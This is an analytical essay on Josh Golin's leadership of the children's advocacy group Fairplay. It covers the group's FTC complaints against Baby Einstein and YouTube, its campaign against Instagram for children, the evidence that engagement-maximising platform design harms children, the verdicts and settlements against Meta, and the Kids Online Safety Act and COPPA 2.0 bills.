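# Josh Golin's leadership of Fairplay and his public positions on children's technology

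## Golin, Fairplay and the turn from advertising to Big Tech

Josh Golin is the executive director of Fairplay, a Boston nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children and against the techniques technology companies use to hold children's attention. Until 2021 the group was called Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood (CCFC). Its early campaigns targeted companies that sold toys, fast food and baby videos. Since Golin took over on 1 July 2015, it has mostly targeted Google, Meta and TikTok, and lately the makers of AI toys.

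The psychologist Susan Linn and a handful of colleagues started CCFC in 2000 with no money and no staff. In her farewell letter, *Changes Ahead for CCFC and for Me*, Linn recalled that other groups were already fighting over food marketing, violence, materialism and sexualisation. She wanted an organisation to address what connected those problems, which she called the commercialisation of childhood: companies had come to treat children as a market, with the result that much of what a child eats, watches and plays with is part of a sales plan. She also argued, in remarks that appear in WBUR's *Protecting Kids From Marketing, Ads, And Commercialization* (2015), that young children cannot tell an advertisement from a programme. If so, the usual defence of advertising, that people know a sales pitch when they see one, does not apply to them.

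Linn left at the end of June 2015, saying that the group was expanding and changing and that she had taken it as far as her skills allowed. Golin, her successor, was an internal candidate who, according to Fairplay's *Staff* page, arrived as an intern in 2003 and never left. He inherited a mailing list of more than 55,000 people and a rule against taking corporate funding. Linn counted CCFC's record of never having taken such money among her proudest achievements, and a group that criticises companies would struggle to be believed without it.

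### Baby Einstein

A case from Linn's years illustrates the method Golin learned. Baby Einstein, which sold videos for infants, had been owned by Disney since 2001, and by 2005 it had annual sales of $200 million and about 90 per cent of its market. On 1 May 2006 CCFC asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to take action against Baby Einstein and a smaller rival, Brainy Baby. The FTC is the US agency that enforces consumer protection and children's privacy law, and Section 5 of its founding act forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. Anyone can send the FTC a complaint, but a complaint is only a request to investigate, and the agency does not have to act on it.

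The Campaign for Commercial-Free Childhood's *Complaint and Request for Investigation* (2006) argued that the companies had no evidence for their promises, for instance that a child watching *Baby da Vinci* would learn the parts of her body in three languages. It also argued that watching television harmed infants, but CCFC had much less support for this claim. Daniel Anderson, a developmental psychologist whom it quoted in support, spoke only of "some weak evidence" of harm.

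That mattered little, because the law puts the burden of proof on the advertiser. In December 2007 the FTC replied that companies must be able to substantiate educational claims about videos for children under two, and that general theories of child development or studies of different products would not be enough. Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood (2008) quoted that reply in a letter asking for the same standard to be applied to a third company, BabyFirstTV. The agency took no enforcement action. The first two companies had agreed to change their websites substantially and to make sure they had evidence for any educational claims, according to Chief Marketer's *Disney Unveils New Baby Einstein Site After Complaints*.

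CCFC then threatened a class action, and in October 2009 Disney offered refunds of $15.99 a disc for up to four discs per household, according to the University of Washington's *Disney offers refunds for Baby Einstein products* (2009). Disney described this as its ordinary satisfaction guarantee. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney's ingenious refund for Baby Einstein* (2009) rejected this explanation, noting that the company asked for no receipts. CCFC later lost its offices, which Landman, in *Disney's Iron-Fisted Marketing to Kids*, attributed to pressure from Disney.

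### The YouTube complaint

The group began to turn towards technology companies before Golin led it. On 7 April 2015, while Linn was still in charge, the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood (CCFC) joined the Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group, in filing the *Request for Investigation into Google's Unfair and Deceptive Practices* (2015). The filing concerned YouTube Kids, Google's video app for young children, and still made a traditional complaint about unfair advertising. In a separate complaint, CCFC had also applied the Baby Einstein argument to Fisher-Price's apps for babies.

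Golin's own big case was about data and relied on a different law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998. COPPA covers children under 13. A company must tell parents what personal information it collects from a child and must get their verifiable consent first. Since 2012 the FTC has counted "persistent identifiers" as personal information. These identifiers, such as a number in a cookie or a device's serial number, let a company recognise a user over time and across websites, and so choose advertisements based on that user's past behaviour. COPPA applies to services aimed at children and to general services that have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's data. YouTube's terms stated that the site was not for anyone under 13, so the case depended on proving that COPPA applied anyway.

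On 9 April 2018 CCFC, the Center for Digital Democracy and 21 other groups filed their complaint, which a law clinic at Georgetown University had drafted. The argument in Center for Digital Democracy's *Request to Investigate Google's YouTube Online Service and Advertising Practices* (2018) follows the statute one requirement at a time:

1. Parts of YouTube are aimed at children. The FTC judges this from things like subject matter, music and cartoon characters. The groups quoted channels' descriptions of themselves, such as that of ChuChuTV, a nursery-rhyme channel with over 15 million subscribers. They also cited an analysis of more than 290,000 videos in "Parenting & Family", a bundle of popular channels that Google sold to advertisers at a premium. At least 69 per cent carried tags built on words like "toy", "kid" or "toddler".
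2. Google knew. The FTC will usually accept that a platform knows if a channel tells it so, or if one of the platform's own representatives recognises the content as being for children. YouTube's executives had done this in public and with some pride. Malik Ducard, its head of family and learning, told an interviewer in 2015 that viewing time in the family category had grown 200 per cent in a year, against about 50 per cent for YouTube as a whole.
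3. Google collected personal information from these viewers. For this the groups needed only Google's privacy policy, which listed device identifiers, phone numbers and location.
4. Google neither notified parents nor asked them. It did stop children under 13 from opening an account, but nobody needs an account to watch YouTube, and Google collected data from everyone who watched.

All of this came from public material. The method is attractive to a small group with no power to demand documents because the group can build a case from what a company tells its advertisers and hand it to an agency that has that power. YouTube first responded by repeating that its site was not for children and pointing to YouTube Kids as the alternative (Spangler, 2018, *YouTube Illegally Tracks Data On Kids, Groups Claim In FTC Complaint*). Golin had already called that position disingenuous for a site "rife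 with popular cartoons, nursery rhymes, and toy ads" (Campaign for Commercial-Free Childhood, 2018, *Advocates Say Google's YouTube Violates Federal Children's Privacy Law*).

The case ended on 4 September 2019, when Google and YouTube agreed to pay $136 million to the FTC and $34 million to New York, whose attorney general had joined the action. The FTC's share was by far the largest sum it had won under COPPA. The agency's complaint had better evidence than the coalition's, including a presentation in which Google told the toymaker Mattel that YouTube led the top television channels in reaching children aged 6 to 11. The settlement also required Google to build a system for channel owners to mark their videos as child-directed, warn those owners that COPPA might apply to them, and train its staff every year. The court order gave the companies four months to comply and let them settle without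 admitting or denying the allegations.

The fine is the result for which CCFC, Golin's group, has the strongest claim to credit. Georgetown Law's *Institute for Public Representation's 2018 Complaint Against YouTube and Google* (2019) credits the clinic's filing with the fine. The FTC was more reserved, thanking the coalition in a press release for a petition with "valuable information". But agencies do not often thank petitioners this way, and the legal theory in the final case is recognisably the coalition's.

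Three commissioners voted for the settlement, and both dissenters wanted tougher terms. Slaughter (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, argued that the order was incomplete because it did not make YouTube check whether channel owners label their videos honestly. Once an owner marks a video as child-directed, YouTube stops tracking its viewers for advertising and shows them less lucrative advertisements, so owners lose money by being honest. Many owners also live outside the United States. Slaughter wanted YouTube to use software to catch false labels. Simons and Wilson (2019), in *Statement of Joseph J. Simons & Christine S. Wilson*, replied for the majority that Google could meet such a requirement with a half-hearted tool, that the tool would also catch channels meant for other audiences, and that the settlement already went beyond what COPPA requires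 of a platform. Slaughter's argument about incentives seems stronger, since Simons and Wilson shared her worry that owners would mislabel videos and offered only a later inspection of channels.

The advocates also thought the $170 million fine was far too small. In Center for Digital Democracy's *Advocates Who Filed the Privacy Complaint Against Google/YouTube Laud Improvements* (2019), they compared it with a reported $750 million a year in advertising revenue from children's videos. The fine equalled less than three months of that revenue. Simons and Wilson reasonably replied that only revenue from behavioural advertising on channels that Google actually knew to be for children counted as unlawful gain, and that in court the FTC would have had to prove that knowledge channel by channel.

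Golin made a different complaint, and it matters more for what his group did next. He was pleased that children would see much less behavioural advertising, but called it "extremely disappointing" that the FTC had not required more substantive changes. He said parents' worries about YouTube, from bad recommendations to excessive screen time, all stemmed from a business model that uses data to maximise watch time and advertising revenue. He may well be right about the business model, but COPPA could not have fixed it, and even a complete win would have left the recommendations running. The law governs data collection, which a parent's consent makes lawful. Simons and Wilson noted that exposure to bad content falls outside COPPA, and that the law lets a company run analytics on children's videos.

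The dispute over data continued after the settlement. Fairplay later led a group back to the FTC after Adalytics, an advertising research firm, reported signs that YouTube was still tracking viewers of videos "made for kids". Bloomberg Tax's *YouTube Accused of Violating Pact Against Tracking Kids for Ads* reports that a Google spokesperson said Adalytics had misunderstood how the advertising works.

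Other complaints have moved more slowly. In December 2018 CCFC and the Center for Digital Democracy told the FTC that Google's app store, Google Play, was recommending apps for young children that broke COPPA and made money unfairly. In May 2020 they accused TikTok of ignoring a 2019 FTC order over its earlier COPPA violations. In February 2021 CCFC complained that Prodigy, a maths game that schools assign to millions of pupils, used manipulative design to sell subscriptions to children. All three complaints were still pending when Golin described them to a Senate committee in February 2023 (Golin, 2023, *Written Testimony of Josh Golin*). The Google Play complaint had by then been pending for more than four years, so the YouTube outcome is a poor guide to what a filing usually achieves.

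### Instagram for children

In 2021 Facebook, now Meta, was planning a version of Instagram for younger children. Because there was no product yet, Fairplay had no violation to report to the FTC, so it organised parents, child development experts and advocates from several countries into a public pressure campaign. The company paused the plan on 27 September 2021, and Golin told the Senate that Fairplay had led the coalition "to stop Meta from releasing" the product.

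The dates make Golin's claim hard to accept as it stands. The campaign had been under way since at least June. On 14 September the *Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee, including a finding that Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. The company backed down thirteen days later. State officials were also pressing it, and the newspaper report Golin cites for his claim ran under a headline about an uproar from "parents, lawmakers".

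The leak therefore seems the likelier trigger, but it would be wrong to leave Fairplay out. Haugen's documents were about teenagers who already used Instagram, and did not by themselves implicate a product for younger children. Fairplay and its allies had spent months campaigning against that product, which made it the obvious one for the company to give up. The evidence supports little more than saying that Fairplay "helped to stop" it, and the company announced only a postponement.

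### The new name

The group renamed itself Fairplay on 23 June 2021, during the Instagram campaign. Angela Campbell, who chaired the board and had been lead counsel on the YouTube complaint, said in Fairplay (2021) that smartphones, tablets and apps designed to "hook kids" had transformed childhood, and that the group's advocacy had changed with them while its name had not. Golin said the group would continue to confront individual companies, but "it's time to demand more systemic solutions". That day it announced a campaign for American rules modelled on Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, which makes the best interests of children and teenagers a primary consideration in the design of any online service they are likely to use.

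The Oak Foundation's programme against child sexual abuse funded that campaign. A group that bans corporate funding still relies on foundations, which have their own priorities. Sexual exploitation came first in the new coalition's list of concerns, though that may only mean that the funder and the group already shared that priority.

Fairplay told its supporters that its values remained the same, and its record partly supports this. The group had worried about screens as well as advertisements since at least 2006, when it argued that television harmed infants regardless of what the packaging promised. The Baby Einstein complaint included Anderson's warning that society was conducting a "vast and uncontrolled experiment" on infants and toddlers. Golin used nearly the same phrase when he opened his 2023 testimony by accusing social media companies of a "vast uncontrolled experiment on our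 children".

But Fairplay now objects mainly to design that keeps children online. Baby Einstein could have satisfied the FTC with honest packaging, and Google could have satisfied COPPA by getting parents' permission first. Neither remedy would stop an app from keeping a thirteen-year-old scrolling at midnight, and by November 2022 Fairplay was petitioning the FTC to treat design that maximises engagement as unfair in itself. Advertising remains part of the argument, mainly as the reason companies want children's time. Fairplay has changed its argument as well as its opponents, and this leaves Golin with more to prove than Linn had, because someone can agree that nobody should advertise to a four-year-old and still doubt that Instagram's design is what makes teenagers unhappy.

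## The argument that platform design harms children

Golin first put his case to Congress on 9 December 2021, before a House subcommittee. According to Fairplay, nobody from the group had testified to Congress before. On 14 February 2023 he gave the Senate Judiciary Committee a longer written version with more than a hundred footnotes. In both, he argued that social media companies design their services to hold children's attention because they earn more when children spend more time on them. He said these designs harm children by exploiting weaknesses that are greater in children than in adults, and that the companies will not stop unless someone makes them.

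### Why companies want children's time

Engagement-maximising design means features a company chooses because they increase how long users spend on a service or how much they do there. The best-supported part of the argument is that companies build such features. More time means more advertisements and more data for targeting them. Golin cited an internal TikTok document that listed user retention and time spent as the two things the app maximises. He also quoted Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, saying that the app ranks posts by how likely a user is to interact with them. The most damaging evidence, which Golin took from a lawsuit against Meta, was a Meta employee's 2020 message, written after internal research found teenagers struggling to control their use. The employee worried that the company had an incentive to make its product "more addictive", and compared intermittent rewards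 to slot machines.

After Frances Haugen's leak focused attention on Facebook, Golin said in an October 2021 statement from Fairplay (2021) that TikTok, Snap and YouTube had the same problems because they had the same business model. He also told the House subcommittee that the harms were "industry-wide". If he is right, punishing one company will not achieve much.

Golin draws on developmental psychology to argue that children are especially vulnerable. Children start needing to fit in with their peers at about six and wanting attention and admiration at about ten, but the part of the brain that regulates responses to social rewards matures much later. At the 2021 hearing, Representative Kathy Castor asked whether young children could regulate their own use. "No, absolutely not," Golin replied, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Holding Big Tech Accountable* (2024),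 and he added that adults get lost in these platforms too. That makes the difference between children and adults one of degree, which is probably enough for his argument, since the law already bars children from casinos even though many adults can't handle them either.

Golin expects no voluntary change from platforms because they compete with each other. He told the Senate that nobody should hope for them to "unilaterally disarm" in the race for young people's attention, because a company that made its app easier to put down would presumably lose users to one that had not. Families cannot easily fix the problem themselves either. A teenager who quits a platform leaves the place where her friends are, and a parent has to work through confusing settings on several platforms at once.

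### The features

Golin sorts the features into three classes. Social manipulation features, such as public counts of likes and followers and prompts to add suggested friends, use children's desire for friends and approval to make them more active on the platform. Golin compared the counts to a school cafeteria that never closes, where everyone can see who is popular. He links these features to bullying and sexual exploitation, as well as to time spent online, because children learn that provocative posts raise their counts and some accept strangers as friends for the same reason.

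Variable reward features reward users unpredictably. The psychologist B.F. Skinner and others found that people and animals keep repeating an action for longer when they cannot predict the reward. An endlessly scrolling feed works this way because most videos are dull, but the next one might be wonderful and is only a swipe away. This research is about people in general, so a claim about children also requires the developmental evidence.

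Algorithmic recommendation systems choose what each user sees by predicting what will keep that user engaged. Golin sees a danger for vulnerable children, because their interests help these systems predict what will hold their attention. He cited a 2022 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which opened new TikTok accounts registered to teenagers and watched or liked videos about body image, mental health and eating disorders. TikTok then showed the accounts videos related to self-harm, suicide or eating disorders every 206 seconds on average, and every 66 seconds if the username contained "loseweight". Because the accounts sought out this material, as a typical teenager would not, the test is better evidence of how the system treats a troubled child than of what most children see.

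Snapchat streaks, one of Golin's favourite examples, illustrate the argument. Snapchat counts the consecutive days on which two friends have sent each other pictures, and resets the count to zero if they miss a day. Snap has a commercial reason to want both friends in the app daily. The counter doesn't help them communicate, but it gives them a reason to send a picture every day. It works by making them feel that their friendship is at stake. Teenagers said they kept streaks going to feel more popular and to show that they cared about the other person. A company that dropped the feature would lose a source of daily use while its rivals kept theirs.

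Golin's argument is weakest on whether streaks harm children. His evidence is teenagers' descriptions of feeling obligated, for which he cites two news articles from 2016 and 2017. Feeling obligated is a burden, and a child with twenty streaks may well lose sleep over them, but he cites nothing that measures whether streaks make anyone depressed or whether teenagers who lose the feature feel better.

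A recommendation chosen to maximise engagement can still help a child. Suppose a fourteen-year-old watches a video about quadratic equations, and YouTube recommends a better one because it predicts that she will watch it. She finally understands the equations. Golin quotes a remark from a former YouTube engineer that addresses such cases. The engineer said that the system optimises watch time, and that if it shows children something good for them, "it is coincidence". On this view, the objection is to the system's goal, which doesn't take into account whether a child is learning algebra or how to starve herself.

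That is a sensible objection, but if the same engagement-maximising system produces both good and bad recommendations, then calling a feature engagement-maximising cannot by itself establish that it is harmful. That requires evidence of what the feature does to children. The label is more useful when more time on a platform does not bring more benefit. At midnight the next algebra video may still be excellent, but the girl would be better off asleep, and a system built only to predict viewing does not take that into account. Autoplay and streaks are easier to criticise than recommendations because they add pressure to stay without offering anything of value.

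### How good is the evidence of harm?

Golin told the Senate that among teenagers who used electronic devices for five or more hours a day, "a staggering 48%" had at least one suicide risk factor. He did not give the rate for light users, which is needed to put that figure in context. The figure comes from Twenge, Joiner and colleagues' *Increases in Depressive Symptoms, Suicide-Related Outcomes, and Suicide Rates Among U.S. Adolescents* (2018), which used a national survey of high school students. The rate was 29 per cent among those who used devices for one hour a day and 33 per cent among those who used them for two. San Diego State University's *Screen Time Might Boost Depression, Suicide in Teens* (2017) gives 28 per cent for less than an hour. Heavy users were therefore about two-thirds more likely to have a risk factor than one-hour users, which is a large gap but much less alarming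 than the 48 per cent figure on its own.

Both measures in the comparison are also broader than their names suggest. A student had a "risk factor" if she answered yes to any of four questions: whether in the past year she had felt so sad or hopeless for two weeks that she stopped some usual activities, had seriously considered suicide, had planned it, or had attempted it. A student who met only the first criterion and never thought of suicide therefore counts. "Device use" covered all computer use outside schoolwork, including playing on an Xbox. Golin's argument is about design, but the survey recorded hours of use and not which features students used, so its results cannot separate apps with streaks and endless scrolling from apps without them.

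Twenge and colleagues could not rule out the possibility that unhappiness leads teenagers to spend more time on their phones, because the surveys covered different students each year and could not show whether the unhappiness or the phone use came first. Twenge, who led the study, acknowledged that such research establishes only a correlation, according to Aspen Public Radio (2017), but she still thought parents should take it as a warning.

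Critics also say the effects are small. The correlation between device use and having a risk factor was 0.12, which means hours of use account for less than 2 per cent of the variation between students. The correlation between social media use and depressive symptoms was 0.05. After adjustment for background, it was 0.06 among girls and practically nothing among boys. Playing sport was linked to fewer depressive symptoms, and that link was much stronger. A small correlation can still matter when nearly every teenager uses the product, but only if it is causal.

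The timing is stronger evidence for Golin's argument. Between 2010 and 2015, as smartphones spread, the share of girls with high depressive symptoms rose from 17 to 26 per cent, and the suicide rate among girls aged 13 to 18 rose by 65 per cent. *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012*, Twenge's later defence of the link, adds that major depressive episodes among girls aged 12 to 17 rose from 13.1 per cent in 2005 to 19.9 per cent in 2017. But the measure behind Golin's 48 per cent figure fits this timing poorly. About 36 per cent of all high school students had at least one of the four risk factors in 2015, roughly the same share as in the late 1990s, before Facebook existed.

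Golin wrote that even if teenagers' existing distress explains some of the correlation, engagement-maximising features are likely to be worse for children who are already distressed. A distressed child may scroll to escape her feelings, and the algorithm may then show her more distressing material. He quoted Haugen's account of Facebook's own research, in which young women who looked at eating disorder content became more depressed and then used the app more.

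This is his best reply, because unhappiness can drive use while use deepens unhappiness, so it no longer matters much which came first. If he is right, the link should be stronger among vulnerable teenagers, and Twenge and colleagues found something like that. Among teenagers who seldom saw friends in person, those who used social media almost daily had more depressive symptoms than those who never used it. Among teenagers who saw friends often, there was no significant difference. The data come from a single moment in each student's life, so they fit Golin's account but don't confirm it. This reply also means that he can't treat the 48 per cent as a measure of the harm devices cause.

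Newer research has helped to show whether screen use comes before the harm. *Digital Media Use and Screen Time Exposure Among Youths*, a 2025 review, describes an American study that followed 11,633 children from the ages of 9 to 11. Each additional hour of daily screen time was associated with 9 per cent higher odds of suicidal behaviour two years later. The review also describes a British study in which girls who spent over three hours a day on social media had more self-harm and depressive symptoms than girls who spent under one. The researchers found no such link for boys or for other screen activities, which suggests that social media may have an effect of its own. Following children over time does not rule out every other explanation, since a troubled home could cause both the early screen time and the later suicidal behaviour.

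Researchers still disagree. *Excessive Screen Time Among U.S. High School Students*, also from 2025, describes the associations as often weak to modest and sometimes insignificant, and criticizes the term "screen time" for grouping activities that have different effects. In 2026, *Longitudinal Effects of Adolescent Digital Media Use on Mental Health* still called the results on depression and anxiety conflicting. On this evidence, heavy social media use probably makes some teenagers worse off, particularly girls and those already struggling. But nobody has shown that design accounts for most of the decline in teenage mental health, and almost nothing is known about how much any single feature contributes.

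### The petition

On 17 November 2022 Fairplay and the Center for Digital Democracy asked the FTC for a rule declaring certain techniques for maximising children's engagement to be unfair practices. Their petition was signed by 21 organisations. Fairplay's earlier complaints had each accused a particular company of breaking the law, whereas a rule would bind the whole industry in advance. Jessica Rich, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, had said at the 2021 hearing that without clear requirements the agency has to examine one company at a time and decide afterwards whether its conduct was unfair.

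A practice is legally unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Golin's argument fits this test quite closely. Immature self-control and the pull of friends are reasons to think that children cannot reasonably avoid the injury. It is harder to prove that a particular feature causes substantial injury, for the reasons above, and the helpful algebra video counts as a benefit to weigh against any injury. Autoplay would be a better candidate for a ban than recommendation in general.

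The petition does not appear to have led to a rule. Golin mentioned it three months after filing it, in Senate testimony in which he mainly asked Congress to legislate.

### The argument in a press release

Golin drops most of the qualifications when he talks to the press. On 7 November 2023, Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, testified to a Senate subcommittee about teenagers' experiences on Instagram. Fairplay published *Josh Golin statement on Meta whistleblower Arturo Béjar’s testimony* (2023) the same day. In it, Golin said that Meta's top executives know their platforms harm children and know how to make them "safer and less addictive", but choose profit. He blamed executives for knowingly allowing harm, whereas the testimony had explained at length how a business model produces harmful design.

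Golin said that every week one in eight teenagers on Instagram experiences unwanted sexual advances, one in five suffers cyberbullying and one in six sees content that promotes self-harm. These figures are better evidence than the 48 per cent because an unwanted sexual advance is a harm in itself, whether or not it later causes depression. The figures don't show how much of this harm comes from Instagram's design and how much from teenagers and predators being on the same service.

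He then called for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill that would give platforms a legal duty of care towards young users. "We don't need more evidence, more documents, or more testimony", he said. This was a fair claim about politics, since legislators often act before researchers agree, but it was wrong about the science. Nine months earlier, Golin himself had asked Congress to give outside researchers access to the platforms' algorithms to better understand the effects on young people.

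### What the juries decided

Further evidence came in court on 25 March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) called the lawsuit the first of its kind. The jurors accepted that the companies had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing. They split ten to two on every question and assigned Meta 70 per cent of the responsibility, according to Good Morning America. *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (Mealey's, 2026) reported damages of $6 million, half of them punitive.

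Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", and Google said that YouTube is not a social media site (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). By July Meta had appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

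The verdict is the closest thing Golin has to official acceptance of his argument, because the jury had to connect design to injury. It considered one woman's case and applied the civil standard of more likely than not. The verdict is compatible with the small average effects in the surveys, because a product can have little effect on most users and still seriously harm a few. Meta's reply is true of teenagers in general but does not address a claim about one of them. The verdict also does not show how common such cases are, since the jury heard only one.

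Later cases against Meta involved larger sums but had less bearing on whether platform design harms children. In October a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading consumers about privacy, according to Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026). That month Meta also settled mid-trial with a teenager who blamed addictive design for her mental health problems, so no jury decided whether she was right, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

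The most important settlement came in August, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The deal ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and resolved claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). It supports Golin's view that companies change little unless pushed, but it fits less well with his warning to the Senate that only "meaningful congressional action" would stop the harm, since the states won these terms without Congress.

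## The laws Golin asks for: a duty of care, privacy rules and room for the states

Golin ended his 2023 Senate testimony by listing seven things that a new law should do "at a minimum". He wanted it to extend privacy protection to teenagers, ban targeted advertising to minors, and require companies to make young users' best interests a primary consideration in design. He also wanted it to prohibit dark patterns (interfaces that manipulate people into spending time or money), open the platforms' algorithms to outside researchers, set minors' accounts to the most protective settings by default, and provide real enforcement, perhaps through a dedicated division of the FTC. He said the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and COPPA 2.0, which would update the 1998 children's privacy law and extend it to teenagers, would together do all of this. A Senate committee had approved both bills in July 2022,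 but neither got a floor vote.

Golin's list did not mention preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. By 2026 Fairplay was treating preemption as a central question about any federal bill.

### What a duty of care requires

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to prevent specified harms, in this case to users who are minors. In negligence law, for example, a shopkeeper has to take reasonable steps such as mopping up a spill, but does not have to guarantee that nobody slips.

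The current Senate version of KOSA would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care" when they create and introduce design features, to prevent or reduce certain harms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). These harms include eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviour. Depression and anxiety count only if the symptoms are objectively verifiable and clinically diagnosable and the disorder is related to compulsive use. Signs of compulsive use count by themselves, as do sexual exploitation, severe threats of violence, financial harm from deceptive practices, and the sale or use of drugs, tobacco, alcohol and gambling. The duty would apply to social media, video games, messaging apps and streaming services that minors are reasonably likely to use.

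The House passed its own version of KOSA on 29 June 2026 as part of the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act), a package of more than a dozen bills. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) requires platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address four harms: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and similar products, and financial deception. Another clause bars interpreting this requirement as a duty of care.

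Both versions use the word "reasonable", so the differences between them are easy to miss. The House version doesn't list any mental health harms. It also requires companies to have policies, whereas the Senate version's obligation applies to the design itself. Under the House version, a company could have a good policy on sexual exploitation without changing its feed.

Suppose a 14-year-old watches a few dieting videos, and the platform starts recommending videos that encourage her to starve herself because it predicts that she will keep watching. Eating disorders are on the Senate list, and the company chose to build the recommendation system. Its liability would depend on whether it had taken reasonable care, for instance by looking for this pattern in minors' feeds and interrupting it once found. The fact that she saw one bad video or became ill would not be enough. A regulator would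 want evidence like the Center for Countering Digital Hate's TikTok test.

The House bill would not require the company to have a policy on eating disorders, but it would still give the girl some protection. A platform that knows she is a minor would have to let her opt out of personalised recommendations or limit them by category, and set each of these safeguards to the most protective option by default. That arguably means her personalised recommendations would start switched off. Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat behind the package, told the House that platforms would have to "turn off personalized recommendation systems that drive user engagement". If he is right, the bill might stop the recommendations without anyone having to decide which videos are harmful. But she could switch them back on, and a girl who already has an eating disorder may be especially likely to do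 so.

Suppose she then types the name of an extreme diet into the search box. The House bill does not require a platform to stop a minor from "deliberately and independently searching for" content, and the version of KOSA the Senate passed in 2024 had the same exception. The exception fits Golin's argument, which is about what companies push at children to keep them online, but it also lets her find videos that may harm her as much as the recommended ones.

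The two cases can overlap, because platforms use searches to decide what to recommend. If the girl searches for the diet on Monday and her feed is full of it on Tuesday, the company chose Tuesday's videos, even though her search prompted them. A careful company could answer her search without using it to choose what she sees next, and the Senate duty would give it a reason to do so.

### Privacy for teenagers

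The Senate passed COPPA 2.0 by unanimous consent in March 2026. That version would extend the existing restrictions to teenagers aged 13 to 16 unless they consent to data collection, according to The Washington Times (2026). The House put a different version into the KIDS Act. Under that version, parents consent for children under 14, and teenagers aged 14 to 17 consent for themselves.

The House version also sets limits besides consent. A company may collect only information that fits the service the teenager is using, unless another law authorises more, and may keep it only as long as it reasonably needs it. She can have her data deleted, and if the company can run the service without that data, it cannot cut her off for asking. It may not use her personal information to target advertisements at her, even if she agrees. It may still show her contextual advertisements, which are based on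 the page rather than the person, such as an advertisement for running shoes beside a video about running.

Golin told the Senate that targeted advertising gives platforms an incentive to put engagement ahead of safety. A ban would weaken that incentive but not remove it, because a platform that sells contextual advertisements still earns more when a teenager watches ten videos than when she watches two. So COPPA 2.0 could do a lot for teenagers' privacy but little about the endless feed, which is why Golin needs KOSA as well.

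KOSA and COPPA 2.0 both depend on when a company counts as knowing that a user is young. In The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*, Golin said the old test of "actual" knowledge has let platforms illegally collect data from children under 13 who say they are older. House negotiators agreed to a tougher test for both bills, under which a company is responsible for what it knew or should have known. Tech Policy Press' *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* describes this as probably close to the Senate's wording, though the weaker test remains in two other parts of the package. Under the tougher test, if a girl entered 1990 as her birth year but otherwise used the app like a 12-year-old, the company could no longer rely on the birth year alone.

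### Room for the states

The KIDS Act would set a floor rather than a ceiling, so states could give minors greater protection than it does. It would displace a state law only where the two conflict, and it would leave state contract, tort and product liability law in place.

States have been moving faster than Congress. In 2022, California passed its Age Appropriate Design Code, which Fairplay supported, and neither Meta's settlement with the states nor the Los Angeles verdict required a new federal law. A weak federal bill that barred states from passing stronger laws could therefore leave children worse off than no bill. Companies have a fair point that running one app under fifty sets of rules is hard, but a uniform rule is worth much less to children if it is weak.

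An earlier House draft would have preempted state child safety laws, but negotiators removed that provision in June. "Preemption was a huge difference between the House and the Senate," Golin told The Record. "That got resolved." Some critics still feared that the House bill would make it harder to sue companies over design features, according to Tech Policy Press. The exception for tort and product liability seems to address most of that concern, though a company on trial would surely tell the jury that it had followed the federal rules.

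### The case against the duty

John Perrino, an Internet Society expert who has followed KOSA for five years and takes no position on it, asked in The Record who decides what is reasonable, and pointed out that the answer can change from one administration to the next. Opponents say this vagueness would lead companies to remove too much. Under the bill, a platform risks a large fine for leaving up a harmful video but no penalty for taking down a harmless one. Opponents expect platforms to remove educational material about being gay or eating healthily along with harmful material. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology said KOSA would let the government "create incentives for censorship".

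This objection is serious in the case of the girl with the dieting videos. Someone who has recovered from anorexia may talk about the same foods, weights and habits as someone promoting it. A cautious company could stop recommending both kinds of video, and the girl would lose the one most likely to help her. The House bill protects minors' access to information about preventing the harms it lists, but a platform can keep a video available without showing it to anyone who doesn't search for it.

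Supporters reply that the duty regulates design, not content. Senator Rand Paul rejected that reply in the Congressional Record in 2024, calling the bill a "Pandora's box of unintended consequences". The reply is more convincing for some features than for others. A regulator can judge autoplay or a streak counter without looking at the content, because these features hold a child's attention whatever is on the screen. But judging whether a recommendation system promotes eating disorders requires looking at what it recommends. The free speech objection is therefore strong in the eating disorder case but fairly weak against rules on compulsive use.

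Golin answered the charge of vagueness in 2023, before anyone had put it to him in its current form. He wanted liability "broad enough to capture current harmful practices" and new features too, because companies would otherwise design around any fixed list. A general duty has that advantage, but companies won't know exactly what it requires until the FTC or a court tells them. Technology companies have a stake in this, and their trade group NetChoice opposes KOSA. House leaders also oppose the duty, and The Record says the duty would expose the industry to many negligence lawsuits.

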